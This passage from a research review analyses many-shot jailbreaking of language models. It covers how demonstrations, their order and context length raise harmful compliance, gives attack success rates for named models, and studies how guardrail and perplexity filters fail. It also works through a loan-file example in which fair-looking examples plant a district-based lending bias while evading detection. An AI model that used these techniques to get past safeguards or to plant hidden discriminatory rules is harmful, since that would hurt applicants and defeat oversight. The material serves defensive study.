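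For a single request, this formula predicts that compliance will stay low at first, rise quickly over a few examples and then level off at P₊. In the doubling example, w goes from 12% after 17 examples to 89% after 23. A power law has no such sudden rise. Averaging over many requests may hide this difference, because if each request has its own prior odds, compliance will jump at a different point for each and the average will rise gradually.

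### Which formula fits better?

Arora and colleagues compared the formulas on toy models, which they trained on sequences from five artificial sources, and on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They tested the larger models on reasoning questions, personality questions and a new many-shot jailbreaking set built from HarmBench. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better.

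| Test | Power law | Bayesian law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy models, fitted to the whole curve | 0.0274 | 0.0279 |
| Toy models, predicted from the first 5% of the curve | 0.0621 | 0.0493 |
| Gemma and Llama models, fitted to the whole curve | 0.1675 | 0.1628 |

In the toy models, the Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its start, which is what a defender would use it for. On the Gemma and Llama models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant, and a plain logistic curve had the lowest average error, at 0.1599. The fits therefore give little reason to believe that models weigh evidence in this way, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proven it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, which likens the process to a temporary fine-tuning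 that moves the request's activation a little further with each example.

The Bayesian law's main advantage is that its parameters are interpretable. Arora and colleagues used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, both on the jailbreaking set and on the personality questions. But with enough examples, the posterior levelled off at a high value in both versions. They conclude that instruction tuning lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour but does not stop the model from learning it from examples. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that training changed C much more than α. It would also explain how a model can refuse every harmful request sent alone and still comply at the end of a long prompt.

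One pair of models with 8 billion parameters is weak evidence for a general claim about alignment, and the toy experiments suggest that the limit isn't absolute. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the toy models on only one of the five sources, small amounts of training mainly shifted the prior. Larger amounts also lowered the models' probabilities for typical sequences from the other four, so the models had begun to lose their knowledge of those sources. The prior moved more slowly in larger models. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computing power, compared with the original training, to do more than change the prior.

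### What this means for the loan files

The same arithmetic applies to a jointly specified task. Suppose a fair loan officer would decline half of all borderline applicants. Each of the 20 loan files is twice as likely under the rule "decline Northgate, approve Riverside" as under fair lending, so together they multiply the odds of that rule by about a million. If the model's prior odds for the rule were one to a million, the files would raise them to about even.

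This evidence accumulates only for someone who tests the same specific rule against every file. Keeping a running total of general suspicion does not do this. A model that assigns the rule zero prior probability would never infer it this way.

The number of files a real model would need is unknown. The demonstrations in these studies were openly harmful, and a rule about districts could have a much higher or lower prior than a general willingness to answer dangerous questions. Safety training probably also affects the two priors differently, because developers train models to refuse requests for weapons, while a request to complete a loan decision looks like ordinary office work.

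### A newer test with images

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, applied the Bayesian idea to models that take images as well as text. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that examples shift the balance between them:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (harmful examples × a) − (harmless examples × b).

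Here a and b are the average evidence from one example of each kind. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so this is the earlier formula with harmless examples counting as evidence for the safe mode.

The evaluation covered five open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5 judged the replies. The table gives the commercial models' attack success rates separately for attacks in images and attacks in text.

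| Harmful demonstrations | GPT-5.4, image | GPT-5.4, text | Gemini 3.5 Flash, image | Gemini 3.5 Flash, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.8% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 29.2% | 39.3% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 44.5% | 35.7% | 47.1% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 52.2% | 46.9% | 55.5% | 50.5% |

The growth from row to row is more informative than the rates themselves, which are not comparable with those from plain many-shot prompts. Zhang and colleagues optimised both the demonstrations and the final request to get past safety training, so even the row with no demonstrations used an optimised request. For the commercial models, they optimised the inputs on a different, open model and hoped the effect would carry over. Their requests came from SafetyBench, whose 13 forbidden scenarios include legal, financial and health advice alongside malware and physical harm, so a "success" doesn't necessarily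 mean a dangerous answer.

Harmful compliance doesn't grow quite as it would under the simple theory, in which every harmful example multiplies the odds by the same factor. For GPT-5.4 with image attacks, the first four examples multiplied the odds of success by 2.7, the next four by 1.6 and the last four by 1.4. This may be because similar examples repeat the same evidence, and a fuller version of the theory subtracts a term for this overlap. Variety made a large difference. On GPT-5.4, attacks with eight examples from a single category of harm succeeded 31.0% of the time, while those with eight examples from eight categories succeeded 46.1%, in line with Anthropic's earlier finding about topics.

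The seven models differed more in their initial attack success rates than in how much demonstrations increased the odds of success. With image attacks, the success rate without demonstrations ranged from 15.8% for GPT-5.4 to 38.2% for the smallest Qwen model. Adding 12 demonstrations multiplied each model's odds of success by 4.3 to 5.9. This is roughly what one would expect if safety training mainly lowers the prior, as Arora and colleagues concluded. The smallest model also had the smallest increase, which fits Anthropic's result on model size, although the differences are modest.

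Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples in a set of eight. With image attacks, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 16.6% with two harmful examples, 30.6% with four, 36.2% with six and 44.5% with eight. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 19.3%, 35.1%, 39.6% and 47.1%. They take this as evidence that the proportion matters, but most of the effect seems to come from the number of harmful examples, which rose with the share because the total was fixed. Four harmful examples alone gave 33.6% on GPT-5.4, so adding four harmless ones lowered the rate by only 3 points. Across both models and all types of attack, the reduction was about 1 to 7 points.

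Two further checks support the theory less than they might appear to. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic formula to some of their measurements and predicted the others with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. These predictions are good, but none of the measurements used more than 12 demonstrations, so they don't show what happens at 256. They also found that activations from one of the Qwen models fit two clusters better than one, three or four. Two modes would produce two clusters, but the clusters could equally appear because a model's activations differ between refusing and complying.

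### Which recent models resist

He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, ran ordinary 256-shot prompts on several recent models as a baseline for a different attack. They averaged the success rates over two sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Success rate with 256 examples |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
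| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% |

Newer models aren't always more resistant. GPT-4o, released in 2024, resisted completely, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025 after its developer had published the attack, was the most vulnerable of the six. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that newer models generally resist better, based on 11 jailbreak methods and 12 Llama and GPT models, but this overall trend may not hold for every type of attack.

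Little is known about why some models resist. A model may have learned to refuse at the end of a long fake dialogue, or a separate filter may block the prompt before it reaches the model. Either could explain the zeros for the two OpenAI models, and the success rate alone isn't enough to determine which. The difference matters to a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because it gets the benefit of the training but not the filter. The two Chinese models in the table have open weights, so they are better candidates for studying resistance in the model itself.

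The GPT-5.4 figures from Zhang and colleagues don't contradict the zero result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because they come from a different model, optimised inputs and a broader set of forbidden requests. A filter that detects a long fake dialogue might also miss a dozen altered images.

Differences in method could also explain some of the spread between models. He and Li's 256-shot tests used from about 32,000 to 157,000 tokens per attack, depending on the model and the set of requests, so the runs may have differed in prompt length or in the number of attempts. Repeated attempts can greatly raise a success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each harmful request without changing the request, and got a success rate of 50% from a strict judge and 100% from simple keyword matching. The gap was wider for attacks written in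 less common languages, where the strict judge gave 2.7% and keyword matching 96.0%. He and Li's three judges disagreed much less. Their success rates for attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 64%, 68% and 71%, so the model's vulnerability is probably real.

A single test at 256 examples also can't show whether a model's success rate is flat or only starts to rise later. He and Li used about 100,000 tokens per attack on the OpenAI models that scored zero, and a million-token window holds ten times as much. Anthropic's method of tracking the probability of a harmful reply could detect a slow rise long before the first success. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside researchers have for open-weight models but often not for commercial ones.

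## Do the examples have to look harmful?

A filter that checks each example separately would find nothing to block if harmless examples weakened a model's refusals as effectively as openly harmful ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmless examples can be as effective, and are often more effective on Llama models. Dai and Patel found that harmless examples usually weaken the attack or make no difference. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. A more likely explanation is that Kim and colleagues also put an openly malicious instruction at the top of their prompts.

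### Harmless and meaningless filler

Kim and colleagues built each prompt from an opening instruction, a long middle and a harmful request at the end. The middle could be up to about 128,000 tokens long, the most their models accept. In each prompt, the middle was harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, an equal mix of the two, one pair repeated many times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, or meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. Most of the models were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

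The 50 requests at the end were hard because the researchers discarded any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered without examples. They ran each condition five times, randomly reshuffling the examples each time, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B with a malicious instruction at the top of the prompt. The examples in all three columns averaged about 250 tokens.

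| Number of examples | Harmful | Harmless | Meaningless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 83% | 5% |
| 8 | 4% | 90% | 61% |
| 64 | 1% | 33% | 14% |
| 256 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 85% | 33% | 76% |

The attack almost always worked with eight harmless examples and almost never with eight harmful ones. The gap was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack worked 22% of the time with harmless examples and 0% with harmful ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the context matters more than its content.

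The paper's best evidence comes from filling the context window with harmful examples of different lengths. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with 128 long examples, 85% with 512 medium ones and 80% with 2,048 short ones, so using sixteen times as many examples didn't help.

The other results fit this conclusion badly. The success rate peaks within the first few examples, drops to almost nothing at 256 examples and, in most cases, jumps when the context window is nearly full. If length drove the attack, the rate would rise down each column of the table. Length can also hardly explain why a single harmless example raised the success rate from 3% to 83%, since it adds only about 250 tokens.

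Content also made a large difference at full length. On Llama-3.1-70B, Graham's essays gave 15%, while unbroken placeholder text gave 95%. On Qwen2.5-7B, 512 harmful examples gave 87%, harmless ones 71% and meaningless ones 10%. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 harmful examples gave 31%, and one harmless example repeated 512 times gave 3%. Even on Llama models, harmless examples did not do better at every length, as the paper states. Harmful ones did far better on the 70B model when the window was full, and on Llama-3.2-3B two harmful examples gave 36%, compared with 10% for two harmless ones.

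Kim and colleagues found that mixing topics did not consistently strengthen the attack, although Anthropic had found that variety did. They suggest that harmful examples may need to be new to the model, and theirs came from public datasets that it may have already seen. Topic still seems to have mattered somewhat. When examples filled the context window, attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 43% of the time with examples about discrimination and 100% of the time with examples about crime.

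### The malicious instruction

All the Llama and Qwen figures above come from prompts whose first lines told the model to drop its safety rules. The researchers also tried harmful examples with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. Llama-3.1-8B then refused every request at every length. On Llama-3.1-70B the success rate stayed at or below 6% up to 256 examples and reached 78% at 512. (The results list the same 78%, with the same spread, for one of the malicious instructions, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

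Kim and colleagues never combined harmless filler with the ordinary instruction. Their results therefore show that harmless text can make a malicious instruction more effective, but not whether it has any effect without one. In the attacks they tested, a filter could still look for the malicious instruction.

Llama's safety training may explain why harmful examples did so badly. Meta fine-tuned the Llama 3 models on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely despite unsafe demonstrations in the context. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this effectively neutralised attacks with as many as 256 examples. After such training, a harmful example may act as a warning, which a harmless one would not. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B support this idea, because harmful examples worked better than harmless ones before instruction tuning and worse after it.

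With Llama-3.1-70B, this defence held against 256 medium-sized examples but failed against 512, and it also failed against 128 long ones. It probably failed because the context window was nearly full rather than because of the number of examples.

A result on Llama-3.1-8B complicates the power law for harmful replies. The negative log-likelihood fell steadily as the number of examples grew, but the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. A steady fall in negative log-likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will soon start to comply.

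### Counting harmful and harmless examples separately

Dai and Patel laid out their demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation and put a harmful request in the last turn. The assistant gives a helpful answer in every demonstration. In a harmless one the user has asked for something ordinary, and in a harmful one for something harmful. The model could learn different things from such a mixture, and Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses:

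- **Total count.** The model learns that this assistant always complies. Harmless and harmful demonstrations then have the same effect, and only their total number matters.
- **Harmful count.** The model already answers ordinary questions, so harmless demonstrations tell it nothing new. Only the number of harmful ones matters.
- **Joint count.** Both numbers matter, but in different ways. Harmless demonstrations might make the model more cooperative in general and so strengthen the attack (amplification), or they might reinforce its usual role as a harmless assistant and so weaken it (dilution).

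The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B with 4 to 128 demonstrations. Each model received 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, twice each with different demonstrations. The WildGuard classifier identified refusals. Without demonstrations, Llama complied with 33.8% of the requests, Gemma with 22.4%, OLMo with 15.7% and GPT-OSS with 10.3%.

The total-count hypothesis clearly failed for Llama, Gemma and OLMo. When Dai and Patel kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and replaced harmless ones with harmful ones, compliance generally rose in these three models. GPT-OSS hardly reacted to either kind. The results were similar when the harmless demonstrations were rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure, so the models seem to respond to what the user wants rather than to how the request looks.

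To choose between the other two hypotheses, they held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones and fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1).

Here p is the probability that the model complies, and N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. The coefficient β₂ is zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, positive if harmless ones amplify the attack and negative if they dilute it. The last column of the table applies the formula, with natural logarithms, to a prompt that gains 31 harmless demonstrations.

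| Model | β₂ | Odds of compliance multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | 1.12 |

If Gemma complied with 60% of requests, halving the odds would lower that to about 43%. This is a real reduction, but the attack would still often work. The amplification in GPT-OSS is too small to matter much, since it would raise a 10% compliance rate to about 11%. The Gemma and Llama figures are consistent with the small reductions that harmless examples produced in the tests with images.

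A mostly harmless mixture made Llama safer than no demonstrations did. With 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower than without any demonstrations, but with 48 harmful ones it was 17 points higher.

### Order and training stage

The regression ignores the order of the demonstrations, which mattered a great deal. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, right before the request, and lowest when they came at the beginning or in the middle. The difference between the highest and lowest compliance rates was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS again showed almost no effect.

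Order could matter even more when few of the demonstrations were harmful. With 16 harmful demonstrations among 64, Gemma complied 51% of the time if the harmful ones came last and 22 to 32% of the time otherwise. With no demonstrations, it complied 22% of the time. The one exception was with 48 harmful demonstrations among 64, when Gemma complied slightly more often if the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than if the harmful ones came last (68.3%).

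These results count against the simplest Bayesian account, in which each example multiplies the odds of harmful compliance by a fixed ratio. A product is the same in any order, so the account would need an extra rule that discounts older examples. In the regression data behind the dilution figures, the harmless demonstrations came first and the harmful ones last, which is usually the best order for an attacker. Placing the harmless demonstrations last would probably dilute the attack more.

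Dai and Patel could also study how training changes the effect, because OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, β₂ was +0.09. By the same formula, 31 harmless demonstrations would raise the odds of harmful compliance by about 37%. At that stage, helpful answers of any kind apparently made the model more cooperative with all requests. The effect was gone after preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it did not return after a final round of reinforcement learning.

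Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but their evidence is a single training run. Preference optimisation also uses its own data, so the data could have made the difference rather than the method. Nor does the result explain why harmless demonstrations lower compliance in Llama and Gemma, since OLMo showed no significant dilution at any stage.

### Copying the format without complying

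A model can learn the format of the demonstrated replies without learning the harmful behaviour. Dai and Patel tested this by starting every demonstrated reply with the same few words, either a neutral label or a phrase that signals willingness to help. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations, Llama used the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals.

Gemma, by contrast, used the willing phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals. When it refuses, it seems to use its own standard form instead of the demonstrated one. OLMo was closer to Llama but copied less.

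Copying the format is therefore poor evidence that a model will comply. When only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama still copied the neutral label at least 86% of the time, even though this mixture made it more likely to refuse. The willing phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma, perhaps because Gemma has learned to treat such openings as suspicious.

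### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict most for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing harmful examples with harmless ones made the attack more successful in Kim and colleagues' tests but less successful in Dai and Patel's.

The malicious instruction is probably the main reason the results differ. In Dai and Patel's prompts, only the harmful demonstrations push the model towards harmful answers, so removing them removes the attack. In Kim and colleagues' prompts, the instruction does this whatever the examples contain, so harmful examples would add little, and they might make the attack easier for a model with Meta's training to recognise.

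Liu and colleagues found, for a different behaviour, that adding one request can make examples very effective even if they do almost nothing alone. When asked to continue in the same manner, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 54% of unrelated questions after harmful advice, and to none after harmless advice of matching length. Neither the request nor the harmful advice worked alone. The request was innocent in itself, unlike the instruction in Kim and colleagues' prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what a malicious instruction would do with harmless examples.

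Length is a weaker explanation. When Dai and Patel made their prompts longer by adding harmless demonstrations, Llama refused more often. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested length more directly by adding up to 200,000 tokens of random text, without any malicious instruction, to tasks for AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's remained very high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half the original rate according to the main text. A long context can evidently change how often a model refuses, but the direction depends on the model.

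Adding harmless text to a harmful request can sometimes weaken a model's refusals. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B from 23.7% to 58.8% this way. The kind of text mattered as well as the amount. This lends some support to Kim and colleagues' broader claim, but dilution with harmless demonstrations strengthened the same model's refusals. This could be because a harmless demonstration shows an assistant doing its normal job, while harmless prose contains no assistant for the model to imitate. Nobody has compared the two in one experiment.

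The choice of requests probably contributed too. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models firmly refused, and Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of them before seeing any examples. It complied with 33.8% of Dai and Patel's requests without examples, so many of those must lie close to the point where the model switches from refusing to complying. A set of demonstrations can be enough to make it comply with such requests. This would explain why harmful demonstrations alone raised Llama's compliance in Dai and Patel's tests but had no effect in Kim and colleagues' tests with the ordinary instruction.

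Kim and colleagues report attack success and Dai and Patel report compliance, but the two measures are nearly the same in practice. Kim and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, which is close to asking whether it refused. Neither team checked systematically whether the answers were useful to an attacker.

This affects how worrying the results are, though it doesn't explain the disagreement. On Mistral-7B, Shah and colleagues found that longer harmless text reduced refusals, but the rate of harmful answers also fell, from 58% to 54.5%. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its scores fell to zero even on harmless tasks. A model near the limit of its context window may agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out. Kim and colleagues could have counted some of these failures as successes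 at 128,000 tokens.

### When harmless examples contain a harmful rule

Neither study tested a jointly specified task such as the one in the loan prompt. Their harmless examples were also harmless as a set. General questions, essays and placeholder Latin contain no hidden rule, and ordinary conversations show only an assistant being helpful. Every prompt also ended with an openly harmful request, which the model could refuse. The loan prompt instead ends with one more loan file. A model that follows the Northgate rule writes "declined", and a judge that checks for compliance with a harmful request has no such request to assess.

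The dilution figures therefore probably don't apply to loan files. In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmless demonstrations seem to help by reinforcing the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which a loan file doesn't trigger. Adding fairly decided files might still weaken the rule "decline Northgate", because every approved applicant from Northgate is direct evidence against it.

A direct test would take fairly little work. A researcher could reassign the decisions in the same 20 files so that each district has five approvals and five rejections, and change the officer's short reasons to match. Since every applicant is borderline, each file would look as innocent as before, and the prompt's length and wording would barely change. The researcher could then give the model the same new Northgate applicants after each version. If it declined more of them after the original files, the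 extra rejections would almost certainly come from the rule, which no single file contains.

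## Can a filter that checks one example or one token at a time catch the pattern?

A filter that checks one demonstration at a time can catch openly harmful examples, and the nearest available test suggests it can do so well. It can't catch a task that only emerges from the examples together if each one could equally well come from an ordinary prompt. A better classifier wouldn't help, because no single example reveals the task. Filters that score single tokens look for strange text, but demonstrations usually read fluently.

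### When every example is openly harmful

Nobody seems to have published a test of a filter that scores each demonstration in a many-shot prompt separately. The closest experiment is in *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026). *LongGuard* studies guardrails, which are classifier models that label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Its method cuts a long text into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guardrail on each one separately and flags the whole text if the guardrail labels any segment unsafe.

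The test used 320 many-shot prompts averaging about 26,000 words. When six guardrails checked each prompt whole, they caught 73.6% of the prompts on average. When they checked it in segments, all six caught every prompt. Much of the difference comes from one guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard, which caught only 10.6% of the whole prompts. In 88.1% of cases, the demonstrations had led it to write something other than a verdict. The other five caught 86.2% of the whole prompts on average. A guardrail is a language model too, so a long run of examples can change its behaviour, and splitting the prompt mostly removes that risk.

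The perfect score is weaker evidence about demonstrations than it seems, because every prompt in the set ends with a harmful request from HarmBench, and that request alone might have been enough to get one segment flagged as unsafe. The segment boundaries also don't match the boundaries between demonstrations, so one segment can hold half a reply or several short exchanges. This hardly matters when everything in the prompt is harmful, but it would matter if requests and replies were suspicious only when paired.

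The bigger gap is the lack of data on false positives, because none of the 320 prompts were harmless. A filter that flags a prompt if any one segment looks harmful has many chances to flag a long harmless prompt by mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments and its mistakes are independent. A harmless prompt of 26,000 words contains about 200 segments of 128 words, so the filter would flag about 18% of such prompts.

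Chen, Wu and Hu did include harmless texts in other tests, where they hid a short safe or unsafe passage in a long filler text. The main test used Wikipedia text as filler, and they had removed anything that their screening guardrails marked unsafe, so false alarms were probably rarer than they would be in practice. With real chat conversations as filler, splitting raised the guardrails' average F1 score from 47.0% to 71.0%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) But about half of the texts in that test were unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored about 67%.

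Splitting probably helps most when an attacker mixes a few harmful demonstrations with many harmless ones. In the Wikipedia test, the share of unsafe texts that guardrails caught fell from 76.0% at about 250 words to 25.1% at about 32,000. When the researchers reached the same length by repeating the unsafe passage, the share fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%, so most of the loss came from the surrounding harmless text rather than from length. In 16,000-word prompts, guardrails were also about 31 percentage points worse at finding a passage in the middle than at either end. A filter that reads short pieces avoids both problems.

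Flagging on any one unsafe segment would still miss the slightly misleading sales emails, which call for a running total.

### Why no per-example filter can find the loan rule

Suppose that every possible demonstration is exactly as common in attacks as in ordinary use. Let A(F) be the probability that a demonstration from an attack belongs to some set F, and let B(F) be the same probability for a demonstration from an ordinary prompt. A per-example filter amounts to a choice of F, the set of demonstrations that it flags. Its detection rate is A(F) and its false-positive rate is B(F). If A and B are the same distribution, then

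A(F) = B(F) for every F.

A filter that checks one demonstration at a time will flag the same share of attack demonstrations as ordinary ones. To catch 90% of attack demonstrations, it would have to flag 90% of ordinary ones too. A larger model, more training data or a panel of experts would change which demonstrations the filter flags, but the two rates would stay equal.

The loan prompt doesn't quite meet this condition. Suppose the files come equally from two districts, and a fair officer declines half of the borderline applicants from each. The table shows how common each kind of file would be under fair lending and under two opposite rules.

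| Kind of file | Fair lending | Rule: decline Northgate | Rule: decline Riverside | Average of the two rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northgate, declined | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Northgate, approved | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Riverside, declined | 25% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Riverside, approved | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |

A defender who already suspects the rule "decline Northgate" can get some evidence from a single file, because declined Northgate files are twice as common under that rule as under fair lending. But a filter that flagged all of them would also flag half of a fair bank's Northgate files, so it would be useless for blocking. If the defender doesn't know which district the rule targets, and attackers are equally likely to choose either, the last column applies. That column matches fair lending exactly, so the filter does no better than chance. A real defender would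 know even less, since the rule might concern age, employer or surname instead of district.

The equality also requires the rest of each file to look the same in both cases. An attacker who invents 20 applicants might leave traces, such as stock phrases, round incomes or reasons for declining that don't fit the numbers. A filter could learn to find those traces, but it would be detecting forgery rather than discrimination, so it would miss the same rule in a bank's genuine files.

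A defender might instead run the filter on all 20 files and block the prompt if it flags any of them. The filter can then block attacks and ordinary prompts at different rates, because flags may cluster differently in attacks. But if it flags a share p of single files, it can block at most a share 20p of attacks. To catch half of the attacks, it would have to flag at least 2.5% of files, and at that rate it would also block about 40% of ordinary prompts with 20 unrelated files.

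The limit no longer applies once the filter compares files. If a prompt follows either rule, any two of its Northgate files have the same decision. If the officer instead declined ten of the 20 applicants without regard to district, two Northgate files have the same decision only 47% of the time. Comparing one pair therefore gives the filter some evidence, but it needs many pairs for strong evidence.

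A similar problem arises in fine-tuning. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that screening samples one at a time can miss attacks made up entirely of harmless-looking samples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

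### How much evidence the whole set contains

Even a detector that reads every file needs enough files. Suppose the officer declined ten of the 20 applicants, and the district had no bearing on the outcome. If the applicants are comparable, every choice of ten is equally likely. Only one of the 184,756 ways to choose ten files from 20 picks all ten from Northgate, so the probability of that split is 1 in 184,756, although each of those ten applicants had a 50% chance of being declined. A detector that flags a perfect split against either district has twice the chance of a false alarm, 1 in 92,378.

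With three files from each district, the same calculation gives a chance of 1 in 20 for a split against Northgate and 1 in 10 for a split against either district. A perfect split in so few files is very weak evidence if attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 carries such a rule, and the rest are identical except that district plays no part. A perfect split in 20 files then makes the odds about nine to one that the prompt carries the rule, while a perfect split in six files leaves them at about a thousand to one against.

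The detector also has to search for the rule, because it isn't given district as the relevant attribute. If it checks ten unrelated attributes that each divide six files into two groups of three, the chance that at least one matches the decisions perfectly by luck is about 65%. With 20 files, it could check a thousand attributes that each split the files evenly, and the chance of a lucky match would be only about 1%.

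An attacker can weaken the evidence by breaking the rule occasionally. If the officer declines eight applicants from Northgate and two from Riverside, the split looks much less suspicious, because one at least that lopsided against Northgate would occur by chance in about one of every 87 sets. The model might learn a weaker bias from such a set, but that bias can still harm many applicants.

This puts the defender at a disadvantage in short prompts, because an attack succeeds once the model follows the pattern, which can happen before the defender has enough evidence to justify blocking a customer. The damage is the same whether the model copies a coincidence in six files or correctly infers the author's intention.

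Longer prompts make it unlikely that a pattern is due to chance, but they don't rule out innocent explanations, such as the flood plain. These hidden reasons would probably cause most false alarms on long prompts, and the calculation above doesn't cover them.

### What the final request and the reply add

In most published tests of many-shot jailbreaking, the final request is itself harmful, so a filter could block the prompt without judging the demonstrations. The unfinished 21st loan file, by contrast, gives a filter even less to detect than the 20 completed ones.

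The model's reply completes the 21st file. If the reply is "declined", the file is one more declined Northgate file, and a fair bank produces many of those. A filter that reads only the last request and its reply is therefore still checking one example at a time, so the same equality applies to it.

If the demonstrations taught the model to write something harmful in itself, such as a threatening letter, an output filter could catch it without knowing how the model learned to write it. The equal-distribution argument is a serious problem only for tasks whose replies look as ordinary as the examples. Discrimination is a clear case because the harm lies in how decisions differ between groups. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) gives a similar example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain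 kinds of client.

A defender who stores the replies can compare them later. If a bank uses the same prompt for 1,000 borderline applicants, half from each district, a strong bias will be obvious from the totals. Bank examiners already make this kind of comparison with human decisions. The comparison works even if nobody has kept the original demonstrations, but it reveals the bias only after the bank has turned people away.

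### Filters that look for surprising tokens

The most common token-level filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. This is the average surprise per token. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The filter blocks a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

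This works well against adversarial suffixes, strings of usually gibberish text that a search algorithm appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, compared such an attack with ordinary harmful demonstrations. The table gives their results for Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. The perplexity in the last row is for five demonstrations, and the success rates are for ten.

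| Attack | Average log-perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request alone | 3.36 | 3% | 3% |
| Request with adversarial suffix | 6.53 | 95% | 0% |
| Request after harmful demonstrations | 1.35 | 64% | 64% |

The filter stopped the suffix attack completely but had no effect on the demonstrations. The same happened on the other two models tested, Llama-2-chat and Falcon. The perplexities, converted from logarithms, are about 29 for the harmful request alone, 685 with a suffix and 4 with demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore made the prompt much more predictable than the request alone.

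Wei and colleagues explain that a prompt with several complete replies reads more naturally than a single request. In-context learning probably contributes too, since each further example of the same kind is easier for the model to predict. Adding demonstrations to strengthen the attack may therefore also make this filter less likely to flag it.

Wei and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, which guaranteed that every plain harmful request would pass. A lower threshold would have blocked ordinary users before it stopped the demonstrations, which had lower perplexity on average than the plain requests.

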